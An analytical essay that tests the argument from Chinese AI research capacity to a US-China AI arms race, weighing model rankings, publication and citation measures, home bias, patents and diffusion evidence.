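# Chinese AI research capacity and the argument for a US-China AI arms race

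## The argument from Chinese science to an AI race

China and the United States build most of the world's notable AI models, and people in both countries often describe the relation between them as a race. Who is ahead depends on what one counts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, China leads the world in AI publications, in citations to them and in AI patents granted. The same survey lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. ("Notable" is a judgement by the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates.)

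Most tests of ability also favour the United States. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking in early December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, was first with 65 points. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was twelfth with 47.

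Some of the puzzle goes away because universities write most of the papers and companies build most of the models. Universities produced 68% of the world's AI publications in 2024. Companies produced about 92% of the notable models of 2025, and Stanford HAI found only one that came from academia alone. A country could easily lead in publications and trail in models. It is still unclear whether university research reaches the companies anyway, through graduates and published methods, and how long that takes.

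### Five premises

Arguments that start from Chinese science and end in American policy rely on a chain of claims, and few of the people who make them spell out the whole chain. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Chinese AI research has matched or passed American research.
2. The strength of Chinese research includes the applied and engineering work on which frontier AI depends.
3. Research of this kind yields frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time.
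4. Rivalry over frontier models is an arms race: a competitive build-up of military capability in which each side responds to the other's.
5. The United States should therefore act in a certain way, for instance by speeding up its own development, denying China chips, or negotiating limits.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual and can be checked against data. Premise 4 depends partly on whether a label fits. Premise 5 is a recommendation, and its "therefore" needs further support, because an arms race can be a reason to develop AI faster or to seek a treaty. The right response depends on whether winning is possible and on the downsides of racing.

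People can also reach premise 5 without the first three. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, written when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, went straight from one model's test scores to the choices facing Washington. Tougher safety rules might slow American companies while China accelerated, looser rules might let dangerous capabilities out, and restrictions on Chinese models might protect American firms at home but lose them users abroad. These concerns don't depend on counts of papers, so refuting premise 3 would leave much of the policy debate unchanged.

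A ranking shows where the best models stand this month. The research premises add a forecast, because a large and growing research base is a reason to expect a different ranking in five years if premise 3 holds.

### How developers make a frontier model

Premises 2 and 3 depend on what goes into a model. A large language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The values start out random, and pretraining sets them. The developer feeds in text cut into short pieces (tokens), and at each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. If the model gave the actual next token probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. An algorithm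 works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Leading developers have repeated this over tens of trillions of tokens, in runs of more than 100 days.

The bill for computation follows from a rule of thumb. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

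Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and then only those count.) A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, would need about 475 years to finish the training. Ten thousand of them would need about 17 days if there were no failures. This is why compute, the processing power for training, testing and running models, comes up in discussions of who can reach the frontier.

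Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The developer then refines it in post-training, using either examples of good answers or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, often ones a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Text written by other AI models helps in post-training, but Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pretraining. Some developers train on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, which is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

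Engineers keep thousands of chips exchanging data without stalling, and they decide what text a model is trained on. Careful selection of that text can replace some of the scale. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the American non-profit Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI describes their results on several tests as comparable and credits the pruning and cleaning of Olmo's training data. "Comparable" is a bit generous, since Stanford HAI's chart shows Olmo 3 at 78% and Grok 4 at about 93% on one of those tests, the 2025 round of an American school mathematics contest. The results are still decent evidence for the claim in premise 2 that frontier AI depends on engineering as well as theory.

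Published research contributes mostly methods, which is a problem for premise 3 because a published method works equally well in either country. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020) named hardware, data and algorithms as the building blocks of AI. It argued that advances in algorithms were unlikely to give either country a durable advantage because the field shared its results so openly.

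The field has become less open since then. Of 95 notable models in 2025, 80 were released without training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or training dataset sizes for several of their largest models. This weakens the 2020 argument, since a secret method can give a lasting advantage. But it doesn't support premise 3, because publication counts don't include secret methods.

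### The developers and their open weights

These are the companies that come up most often:

| Developer | Country | Main models | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude | AI start-up |
| OpenAI | US | GPT | AI start-up |
| Google | US | Gemini | Search and advertising |
| Meta | US | Llama, Muse | Social media |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | Grok | AI start-up |
| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Side project of a hedge fund |
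| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Start-up with founders from Tsinghua University |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM | Spun out of Tsinghua University |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Online retail |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seedance (video) | Owner of TikTok |

The Chinese half of the table could be much longer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the phone maker Xiaomi. The food-delivery company Meituan released a model, LongCat 2.0, in June 2026 and trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that having so many developers protects China, because it would still be competitive if one or two of them failed.

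The contrast may be exaggerated. In Stanford HAI's count for 2025, Alibaba had 11 of China's 30 notable models and OpenAI had 19 of the 50 American ones, so the developer with the most models accounts for nearly the same share in each country.

The last column of the table is relevant to premise 3. Tsinghua faculty and graduates founded four of China's best-known AI start-ups (Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu), according to the security company Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). Research seems to lead to models here through the people who go on to found companies. But DeepSeek, which changed foreign opinion more than any of these start-ups, came out of a trading firm.

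Many of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can reproduce it. Hardly any large developer releases all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe.

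In 2023 the important open-weight models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Nine of the ten that Lambert lists between January 2025 and August 2026 are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The motive for releasing weights is at least partly commercial, since others can then run the model on their own computers, and it can reach far more users than its maker could afford to serve. Open weights also complicate the picture of a race, because American companies can use China's best open models.

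### From the 2017 plan to Kimi K3

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, for some of its AI to lead the world by 2025, and for the country to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, in *Full Translation*). The 2030 target for the core AI industry was more than 1 trillion yuan, about 148 billion dollars at the time.

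American writing about the race often quotes the 2030 goal, usually in that form. The English notice from China's State Council, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), uses the softer "a global innovation center". The Chinese phrase (世界主要人工智能创新中心) has no article, and 主要 can mean "main" or "major", so both readings are possible. The difference shouldn't be given too much weight, because the plan elsewhere calls AI a new focus of international competition, refers to seizing the strategic initiative, and lists national defence among the uses of AI.

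According to a less famous passage in the plan, China in 2017 already ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patented inventions, but was "lacking major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued the first broad export controls on AI hardware, requiring licences to sell China advanced chips and the tools for making them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists the controls among the pressures that may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

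DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. R1 competed with OpenAI's o1 at a lower cost. The following week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, then the largest such loss in American history. Headline writers called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

Kimi K3 was released on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57, third in the world behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Axios declared that the commanding American lead was gone. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a less favorable result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed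 an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 had slipped to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking by mid-September. By December its successor, K3.1 Pro, was twelfth. But in late October Artificial Analysis had added harder software and research tasks and more questions that are not public, and under the previous version K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth, according to 祁. The fall in rank therefore reflects both new American models and a new test, and the scores of 57 in July and 47 in December aren't on the same scale.

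### Research capacity, model capability and national power

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating different quantities as one. ABC News, for example, listed model capabilities, research and citations together as areas where the United States had long been ahead, then illustrated China's progress almost entirely with model releases.

Research capacity, the subject of premises 1 and 2, is a country's ability to produce new scientific and technical knowledge. It includes researchers, institutions, money and output. The 2017 plan shows that a country can have a large research output and still lack the results it most wants.

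Premise 3 is supposed to support a conclusion about the capability of the best model. The usual measure of the gap between US and Chinese models is the lag, the time between a US model first reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, while Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December. The two figures come from different models and tests, so they can't show that the lag shrank.

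The national power a country gains from AI, in wealth, influence and military strength, is harder to assess. It depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, public services and armed forces. Recorded Future expected diffusion to matter more than innovation in deciding which country benefits, but could not tell whether the United States or China was ahead in diffusion. A model can also spread even if it trails on tests. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI judged that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance and adoption but had contributed to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models.

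Premise 4 depends on the military part of national power, which premises 1 to 3 do not establish. To gain military power from a model, a country has to turn it into something its army can use, buy it, and train people to rely on it. A country with the second-best model could do this faster than the country with the best one. The 2017 plan calls for the two-way conversion of civilian and military research, which is evidence of what Beijing wanted nine years ago but only weak evidence of what its armed forces can do with AI now.

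## Chinese AI research measured by papers and citations

Whether Chinese AI research has matched or passed American research (premise 1) depends on how one measures the scientific gap, the difference between two countries in research output or influence. Five measures come up in the argument:

- Volume is the number of papers a country publishes, or its share of the world total. It shows how much research goes on, good and bad alike.
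- Citation share is the fraction of all citations that go to a country's papers. It reflects influence, but a country can raise it just by publishing more.
- Citations per paper takes out the effect of size. A country with a few excellent groups can do well here and still contribute little overall.
- The share of most-cited papers covers only papers above some cut-off, such as the top 10% or the top 100. The idea is that a few papers matter far more than the rest.
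- Papers at leading conferences are an earlier signal. AI researchers send much of their best work to conferences such as NeurIPS, where reviewers turn down most submissions, so there is no need to wait for citations.

### Totals, averages and the very top

Stanford HAI gives shares of publications and citations for 2024. Dividing one by the other gives a rough measure of influence per paper:

| | Share of AI publications | Share of AI citations | Citation share ÷ publication share |
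|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 20.6% | 1.16 |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.6% | 1.73 |
| Europe | 11.1% | 19.5% | 1.76 |

A value of 1 in the last column means that a country's papers are cited at the average rate for all AI papers. China has more citations in total than the United States, but the average American paper is cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one. Europe's ratio is slightly higher than that of the United States, yet hardly anyone thinks Europe is ahead in AI, so the ratio is not a reliable ranking of ability.

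The American ratio is also less reliable than it looks. Between 2023 and 2024, the US share of publications fell by 3 percentage points, while its share of citations only slipped from 13.0% to 12.6%. With the 2023 figures, the ratio would be about 1.27. The share of papers with no known country jumped in the same year, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the underlying database. If the US publication share fell because American papers lost their country data, part of the American lead in citations per paper is an artefact. Missing country data would also raise China's ratio, so the net effect on the comparison between the two countries is hard to determine.

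At the very top the United States is still ahead, but not by much. Stanford HAI listed the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year and credited every country with an author on them:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The American decline is steady, while nearly all of China's gain came in 2024. Papers from that year have had the least time to collect citations. American papers were still about 2.7 times as likely as Chinese ones to make the 2024 list.

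Does the total matter more, or the average? Rodríguez-Navarro (2026), in *Improving disruptive research in the EU*, puts the papers behind major breakthroughs at roughly 1 in 10,000, and treats a country's supply of them as the product of size and efficiency:

expected top papers = number of papers × chance that any one paper reaches the top

Research on graphene, a form of carbon, is an extreme case. China published 29,267 papers on it in 2021–2022 and the United States published 1,859. Rodríguez-Navarro considers the American system more efficient, but Chinese papers appeared to dominate the most-cited group because there were about sixteen times as many of them. He advises caution because the papers had little time to gather citations. A larger output does not always lead to more highly cited papers. In 2016–2020 the European Union published 9,049 graphene papers and the United States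 5,802, but only 27 of the EU papers were in the world's top 1%, compared with 125 of the American ones.

Premise 1 is about capacity, and total citations seem a better guide to that than citations per paper. A country benefits from its best few hundred papers even if it also publishes tens of thousands of forgettable ones. The American lead in citations per paper is therefore less reassuring for Washington than it sounds.

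### Missing countries, double counting and the definition of AI

Stanford HAI takes its papers from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, and 39.3% of the AI publications from 2024 had no known country. If those papers had the same mix of countries as the rest, China's real share would be about 29% and America's about 12%, but there is no particular reason to expect the same mix. At least some of the missing countries can be identified. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, raised the share of papers with a known country from 42.6% to 78.2% by searching author profiles.

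Stanford HAI's figures also cover only papers in English, which presumably understates China's volume. They count a paper once for every country where an author works, so a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China counts as a full paper for each country. This overstates the output of countries that collaborate a lot abroad.

The alternative is fractional counting, which splits each paper's credit. Hung (2026), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used fractional shares that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, publishes from OpenAlex. A paper with four American affiliations, one Chinese and one French gives the United States 4/6 of a paper and the other two countries 1/6 each. Only papers with a known affiliation count, about 51% of the total. Hung found these shares:

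| | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |

China's share of AI papers in 2024 was 33.1%. Stanford HAI's figure is 17.8%, but it rises to 29% when papers of unknown country are excluded, which removes most of the difference. The table also shows that China's share fell by more than a third between 2010 and 2015 before it recovered, so projecting the trend forward is risky.

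Hung and Stanford HAI reach opposite results on influence per paper. In the OECD data, a paper is high-impact if its citations per year since publication are in the top quarter of its field. Among the twelve countries and blocs compared, China had about 48% of high-impact papers and 38% of all papers in 2025, a ratio of roughly 1.26. The American ratio was a little under 0.9.

The top-quarter cut-off may be part of the explanation, because a paper only has to be fairly good to meet it, and a landmark paper counts no more than solid routine work. But Hung also reports more citations per paper for China, about 38 against 15 for the United States in 2025. An average of 38 citations within about a year of publication would be extraordinary in any country, so the number probably reflects a quirk of the data. Since both results come from OpenAlex, it seems unsettled which country leads per paper.

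Which country publishes more AI research can depend on how AI is defined and which sources are searched. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found 14% more AI publications from the United States than from China, long after the date at which Hung puts China ahead. Totals also hide differences between topics. In research on bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 papers with American authors and 60 with Chinese authors.

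### Home bias

Researchers everywhere cite their compatriots more than one would expect, which matters for a country with as many researchers as China. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, looked at 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading journals across 20 fields. Their benchmark is a world in which each country hands out citations in proportion to its size, so that a country with 15% of the world's papers would supply 15% of the citations to anybody's work, including its own. Home bias is the excess over that:

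home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of world publications

China's citation bias is 42.3 percentage points (57.2% − 14.9%), the largest of any major country, compared with 15.9 points (37.1% − 21.2%) for the United States. China's was also the largest in 18 of the 20 fields, and controlling for distance and language didn't shrink it.

To correct the rankings, Qiu and colleagues scaled each country's home citations down to the benchmark, which removes a fraction of its total citations equal to its home bias. China's total falls from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, and it drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The United States falls from 81 million to about 68 million and stays first.

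This correction is large, but it doesn't carry over neatly to AI today because the totals cover 22 years, and China was a minor contributor for much of that time. Its share of top-journal articles in computer science rose from 2.4% to 42.5% over the period. Applying the same discounts to Stanford HAI's citation shares for 2024 would lower China's from 20.6% to about 12% and the United States' from 12.6% to about 11%, leaving China narrowly ahead. This rough calculation probably discounts China's share too heavily, because a country that writes a larger share of the papers should also supply more of the citations.

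Deng, Ma and Liu dispute that Chinese papers cite other Chinese papers unusually often in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026). They randomly shuffled the citations of some 45 million papers in the Web of Science, a commercial database, while keeping each paper's number of references and citations and the publication years. They then divided each country's actual rate of home citation by its rate in the shuffled network. China's ratio was above 1 but lower than those of the United States, India, Britain and Germany, and it has been falling.

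Much of the disagreement arises because Qiu and colleagues subtract a country's share of the world's papers from the share of its citations that come from home, while Deng and colleagues divide the second by the first. A small country with 4% of the papers and 16% of its citations from home would have an excess of 12 percentage points and a ratio of 4. On the *Paper tiger?* figures, China has an excess of 42 points but a ratio of only 3.8, so it is the worst offender by excess but slightly better than the small country by ratio. Growth also pulls the ratio down automatically, because the highest possible ratio is 6.7 for a country with 15% of the papers and 3.3 for one with 30%. Subtraction is the right choice for correcting a ranking, because it gives the share of citations that are in excess. But Deng and colleagues have a good point about what the excess means. When a country leads a field,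 much of the work most worth citing is its own, and neither study can separate that from favouritism.

Citation counts can also be biased against Chinese research. In a separate paper on chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found that American researchers cite Chinese articles 28% less than articles from other countries, even after careful controls for quality. Discounting home citations without also adjusting foreign ones would therefore underrate Chinese research.

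The same separation exists in AI. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) studied NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but received only 9% of the citations in American papers. American papers cited European work more often, although the sample had six times as many Chinese papers as European ones. (The final sample was only 1,792 papers, because it excluded multinational companies, mixed teams and authors who couldn't be placed.) *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) found the same pattern in nearly 2 million AI papers. Chinese and American researchers cite each other and work together less than the size of their output predicts, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021.

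If the two communities mostly read their own work, citation totals partly reflect each community's size. Conference acceptances therefore deserve some weight, because reviewers judge a paper before anyone has cited it. Zhao and colleagues put Chinese institutions at 13.6% of NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021, second to the United States. These shares are five years old, and the American share includes papers from American multinationals even when the authors work elsewhere, so the data show China rising quickly but not which country leads now.

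One more test tries to get at originality directly. Deng and colleagues calculated, for each paper and each of its references, whether later researchers cite the paper instead of the reference or alongside it:

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the older reference. A score near 1 means the new paper has replaced the older reference. On this measure, averaged over a paper's references, Chinese work has been converging with Western work since 2000. It still lags on a companion measure of whether a paper keeps its standing once others build on it, but that gap is narrowing. These results cover all of science, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

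### The ASPI tracker and the Nature Index

The most quoted evidence for Chinese dominance comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Its Critical Technology Tracker counts papers in the most-cited 10% for each of 74 technologies over a rolling five years. Each author of a five-author paper gives their country 20% of the credit (ASPI, 2024). According to *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, an article in The Strategist on the March 2026 update, China led in 69 of the 74 technologies for 2021–2025, up from 66 a year earlier. One of the three it gained was natural language processing, the field that produced large language models.

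ASPI also rates the risk that a country will gain a monopoly. The risk is high if the leader publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the runner-up and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. Machine learning and advanced data analytics moved into the high-risk group in 2026. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* reported that computer vision and generative AI were already in the group in the previous update.

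Some Chinese commentators consider the tracker propaganda. Asia Times quotes a columnist at the news site Guancha who calls ASPI "a notorious anti-China think tank" that hypes China's lead to push Western allies closer together. ASPI's motives don't change the counts, but they might have influenced its use of the word "monopoly", which is a poor fit for research that anybody can read. The Strategist says the tracker measures research effort, not a country's current level in a technology. It then treats that effort as a sign of the country's future level, which assumes premise 3 without arguing for it.

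The Nature Index, from the publisher Springer Nature, counts papers in a fixed list of selective journals and divides the credit for each paper among its authors. This avoids the home-bias problem because editors and referees choose the papers, but the list grew out of the natural and health sciences and suits chemistry much better than AI. The result can also depend on which journals are counted. Deng and colleagues found the United States still ahead of China in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, while Qiu and colleagues used a broader set of top journals and found that China was the largest publisher in 7 of 20 fields by 2021.

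Which country leads depends on how selective the measure is. China is far ahead in total papers, in the top quarter and in the top 10%. The United States has a small and shrinking lead in Stanford HAI's top 100, which is about 0.04% of a year's AI papers. Premise 1 is therefore mostly right about published research, with some doubt about the average paper and the very best ones.

### Papers written with AI

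Paper counts used to be a rough measure of research capacity because a paper took months of skilled work, so the number of papers roughly followed the number of active researchers. That link is weakening. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers before publication, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The number of scientists surely didn't also double in the last two of those years, and Boboris names AI tools as one of the causes of the growth. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

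On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month while it decides what to do. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv still received about 42,000 papers that month. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the scientific record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. If so, the cap is another reason future counts will be hard to compare with past ones.

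Some papers also cite work that does not exist. A study reported by The Next Web found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. Such references are still far too rare to change a national ranking.

The 2024 figures from Stanford HAI predate most of this growth, so they remain usable. Counts for 2026 will be much harder to interpret. Some of the extra papers will be real research that AI made faster, which does reflect greater national capacity, but others will be padding. A rise in a country's share could come from better science, more researchers or just heavier use of writing tools, and the count doesn't show which.

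### Frontier work that never becomes a paper

All of these measures give an incomplete picture of research at companies. Companies made 91.6% of the notable models of 2025, but Stanford HAI credits industry with only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 17 for 2021 and 19 for 2022. The six must be papers that companies wrote without universities, because Google alone contributed to seven of the 100 and Microsoft to five. Companies still contribute to influential research, but they publish much less of it on their own than they did before ChatGPT.

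The research missing from publication databases is probably more American than Chinese. Companies account for about a quarter of American AI publications and 18% of Chinese ones, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the developers that now withhold the most. Hung suggests that America's share may have fallen partly because research moved from universities to company labs and no longer appears in the databases, and points to earlier studies in which the most-cited researchers were the most likely to move. If this is right, the counts exaggerate China's lead in research as a whole by an unknown amount.

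The gap between citation counts and model performance is clearest in natural language processing. China took the lead in highly cited papers in the field for 2021–2025, but none of its language models was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis ranking in early December 2026. A country's paper count includes a university's published tests of a company's finished model, but not the training methods the company keeps secret.

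## Applied and engineering strength: patents, products and adoption

Premise 2 is the claim that China's strength includes the applied and engineering work on which frontier AI depends. This covers several different activities, and a country can be good at one and poor at another. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, mentions an example of each:

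| Activity | Aim | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Understand how something works | Scaling laws, which describe how models improve as parameters, data and compute grow |
| Applied research | Solve a practical problem with a new method | A model for images and text, from the company Megvii and two Chinese universities, that runs on consumer graphics chips |
| Engineering | Make a system reliable and affordable | Keeping a training run going when some of its thousands of chips fail |
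| Diffusion | Get a technology into wide use | A factory in Guangdong that checks its products with cameras and AI |

Patents are mainly evidence about applied research and engineering, while robot installations, downloads and user numbers are evidence about diffusion.

### Patent counts

Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. China had 74.2% of them. The United States had 12.1%, down from its peak of 42.8% in 2015. The gap per person is much smaller. China had 7.0 AI patents per 100,000 people, the United States had 4.7, and South Korea had 14.3.

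Neither country's patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers have to decide which patents count as AI. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found serious errors in the dataset that most American studies start from. Only 40.5% of the patents it labelled as AI were really about AI, and it identified only 37.5% of actual AI patents. Fang and colleagues took a language model already trained on patent texts and trained it further on hand-labelled examples. In tests on examples held back from training, 97.0% of the patents this model labelled as AI were about AI, and it identified 91.3% of actual AI patents. Its accuracy in practice is probably lower, because real patents include more borderline cases than hand-picked examples do. They had no labelled Chinese patents to test it on, so they checked that the Chinese patents it picked out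 cited American AI patents, and shared their vocabulary, more than other Chinese patents did.

By this classifier's count, China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197. The Chinese figure alone is larger than Stanford HAI's worldwide total for that year, about 121,000. The two studies clearly use different definitions of an AI patent, so relying on either count would be unwise.

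AI made up 20.5% of all patents granted in China in 2023 and 21.2% of those granted in the United States. China grants about four times as many patents overall, and its lead in AI patents is about what one would expect from that alone. These figures count patents by the office that granted them, so the American total includes patents held by foreign companies such as Samsung, Canon and Sony.

Patents are weak evidence about frontier models in either country. In the United States, IBM and Microsoft hold the most AI patents in nearly every subfield, but few people would call IBM a frontier developer. In China, State Grid, the main electricity company, ranks high in several subfields. Developers also have good reason not to patent valuable training methods, because a patent would show rivals how they work.

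### Are the patents any good?

The United States has a clear lead in patent citations. Stanford HAI found that American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, while Chinese patents received 29.8%. American patents were more common early in that period, so they have had longer to be cited. But Stanford HAI also compared patents at the same age, and estimated that 19% of American AI patents were still uncited ten years after publication, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

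Part of this gap may come from patent disclosure rules. American applicants must tell the patent office about relevant earlier work they know of, so American patents tend to have long reference lists. Since patents mostly cite others from the same country, these long lists give American patents more citations.

Fang and colleagues used share prices to test the common suspicion that Chinese companies and universities file worthless patents to collect subsidies or meet official targets. They measured how much a company's shares rose, beyond the general movement of the market, when it received a patent. If a company worth $10 billion gains an extra 0.1%, investors seem to value the patent at roughly $10 million, though the actual method also has to separate the patent from other news. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both China and the United States, and in every subfield. The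 average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, which Fang and colleagues attribute to differences in the size of the two markets.

This is decent but inconclusive evidence against the view that the patents are junk. A patent that brings in a subsidy also has value to shareholders, and investors may have been excited about anything to do with AI.

The method also works only for companies with traded shares. Universities have no share price, so Fang and colleagues instead checked whether private companies cite university patents, according to *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the study by Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI). On a scale that adds up to 1, private Chinese companies' tendency to cite AI patents was 0.321 for patents held by state-owned companies, 0.212 for those held by universities and other research institutions, and 0.467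 for those held by other private companies. For American companies, the figure for research institutions was 0.475. University inventions therefore reach companies in both countries, which gives premise 3 some support, but the Chinese figures are no evidence that China is unusually good at this.

### Who learns from whom

Fang and colleagues also asked how much each country's inventors rely on the other's work. For Chinese patents, their measure is:

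reliance on US work = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors are as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one. If they made 2,000 citations to a stock of 1 million American patents and 8,000 to a stock of 2 million Chinese ones, the measure would be 0.002 / 0.004 = 0.5, which indicates a preference for domestic work. Dividing by the number of patents matters because China's stock has grown so fast that citations to it would rise even if nobody's habits changed.

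Chinese and American patents have relied more on each other's work since about 2005, despite worsening political relations. But Chinese AI patents rely on American work more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents rely on Chinese work less than other American patents do. This imbalance is largest in algorithms and data-heavy fields and smaller in hardware. In a later summary, Fang and colleagues call this "integration without symmetry" and infer that China is more exposed than the United States to restrictions on the exchange of knowledge.

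Stanford HAI reports nearly the opposite, that American filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings seldom cite American ones. Differences in the length of reference lists may explain the conflict. If a typical American patent has 40 references, two of them Chinese, and a typical Chinese patent has five, one of them American, then a simple count shows more citations going from the United States to China. Yet 20% of the Chinese patent's references are American, while only 5% of the American patent's references are Chinese. Fang and colleagues compare foreign citations with domestic ones, which removes the effect of list length, so their measure is the better guide to which country depends more on the other. However, their data end in 2023, before DeepSeek and Moonshot released the models that made them famous.

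### "0 to 1" and "1 to 10"

The citation pattern fits a popular view that, in technology, China improves ideas well but rarely originates them. Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argued for this view in a September 2025 essay, available in English in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. Huang considers China weak at going from "0 to 1", which means creating something new, and excellent at going from "1 to 10", which means improving it, making it cheaply and selling it widely. In the 2010s, for example, Americans laid the foundations of modern AI, while Chinese companies used Nvidia's chips and Google's free software to apply it to online shopping and financial risk control.

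Huang offers a cultural argument and fieldwork as support. Following the philosopher of science Wu Guosheng, Huang believes that Chinese tradition values useful learning but lacks the ideal of pursuing knowledge for its own sake, the usual source of original discoveries. In the fieldwork, people at research institutes and companies around Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang were much less confident about China's technology than the Chinese public. Most rated it as mid-level, with clear gaps in advanced chipmaking, industrial software and precision instruments.

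The fieldwork is more convincing than the cultural theory. A centuries-old tradition can't easily explain why China's share of the most-cited AI papers has changed so much in a few years. The United States was itself something of a "1 to 10" country before the First World War, when it grew faster than Britain and Germany largely by spreading manufacturing methods through its industries.

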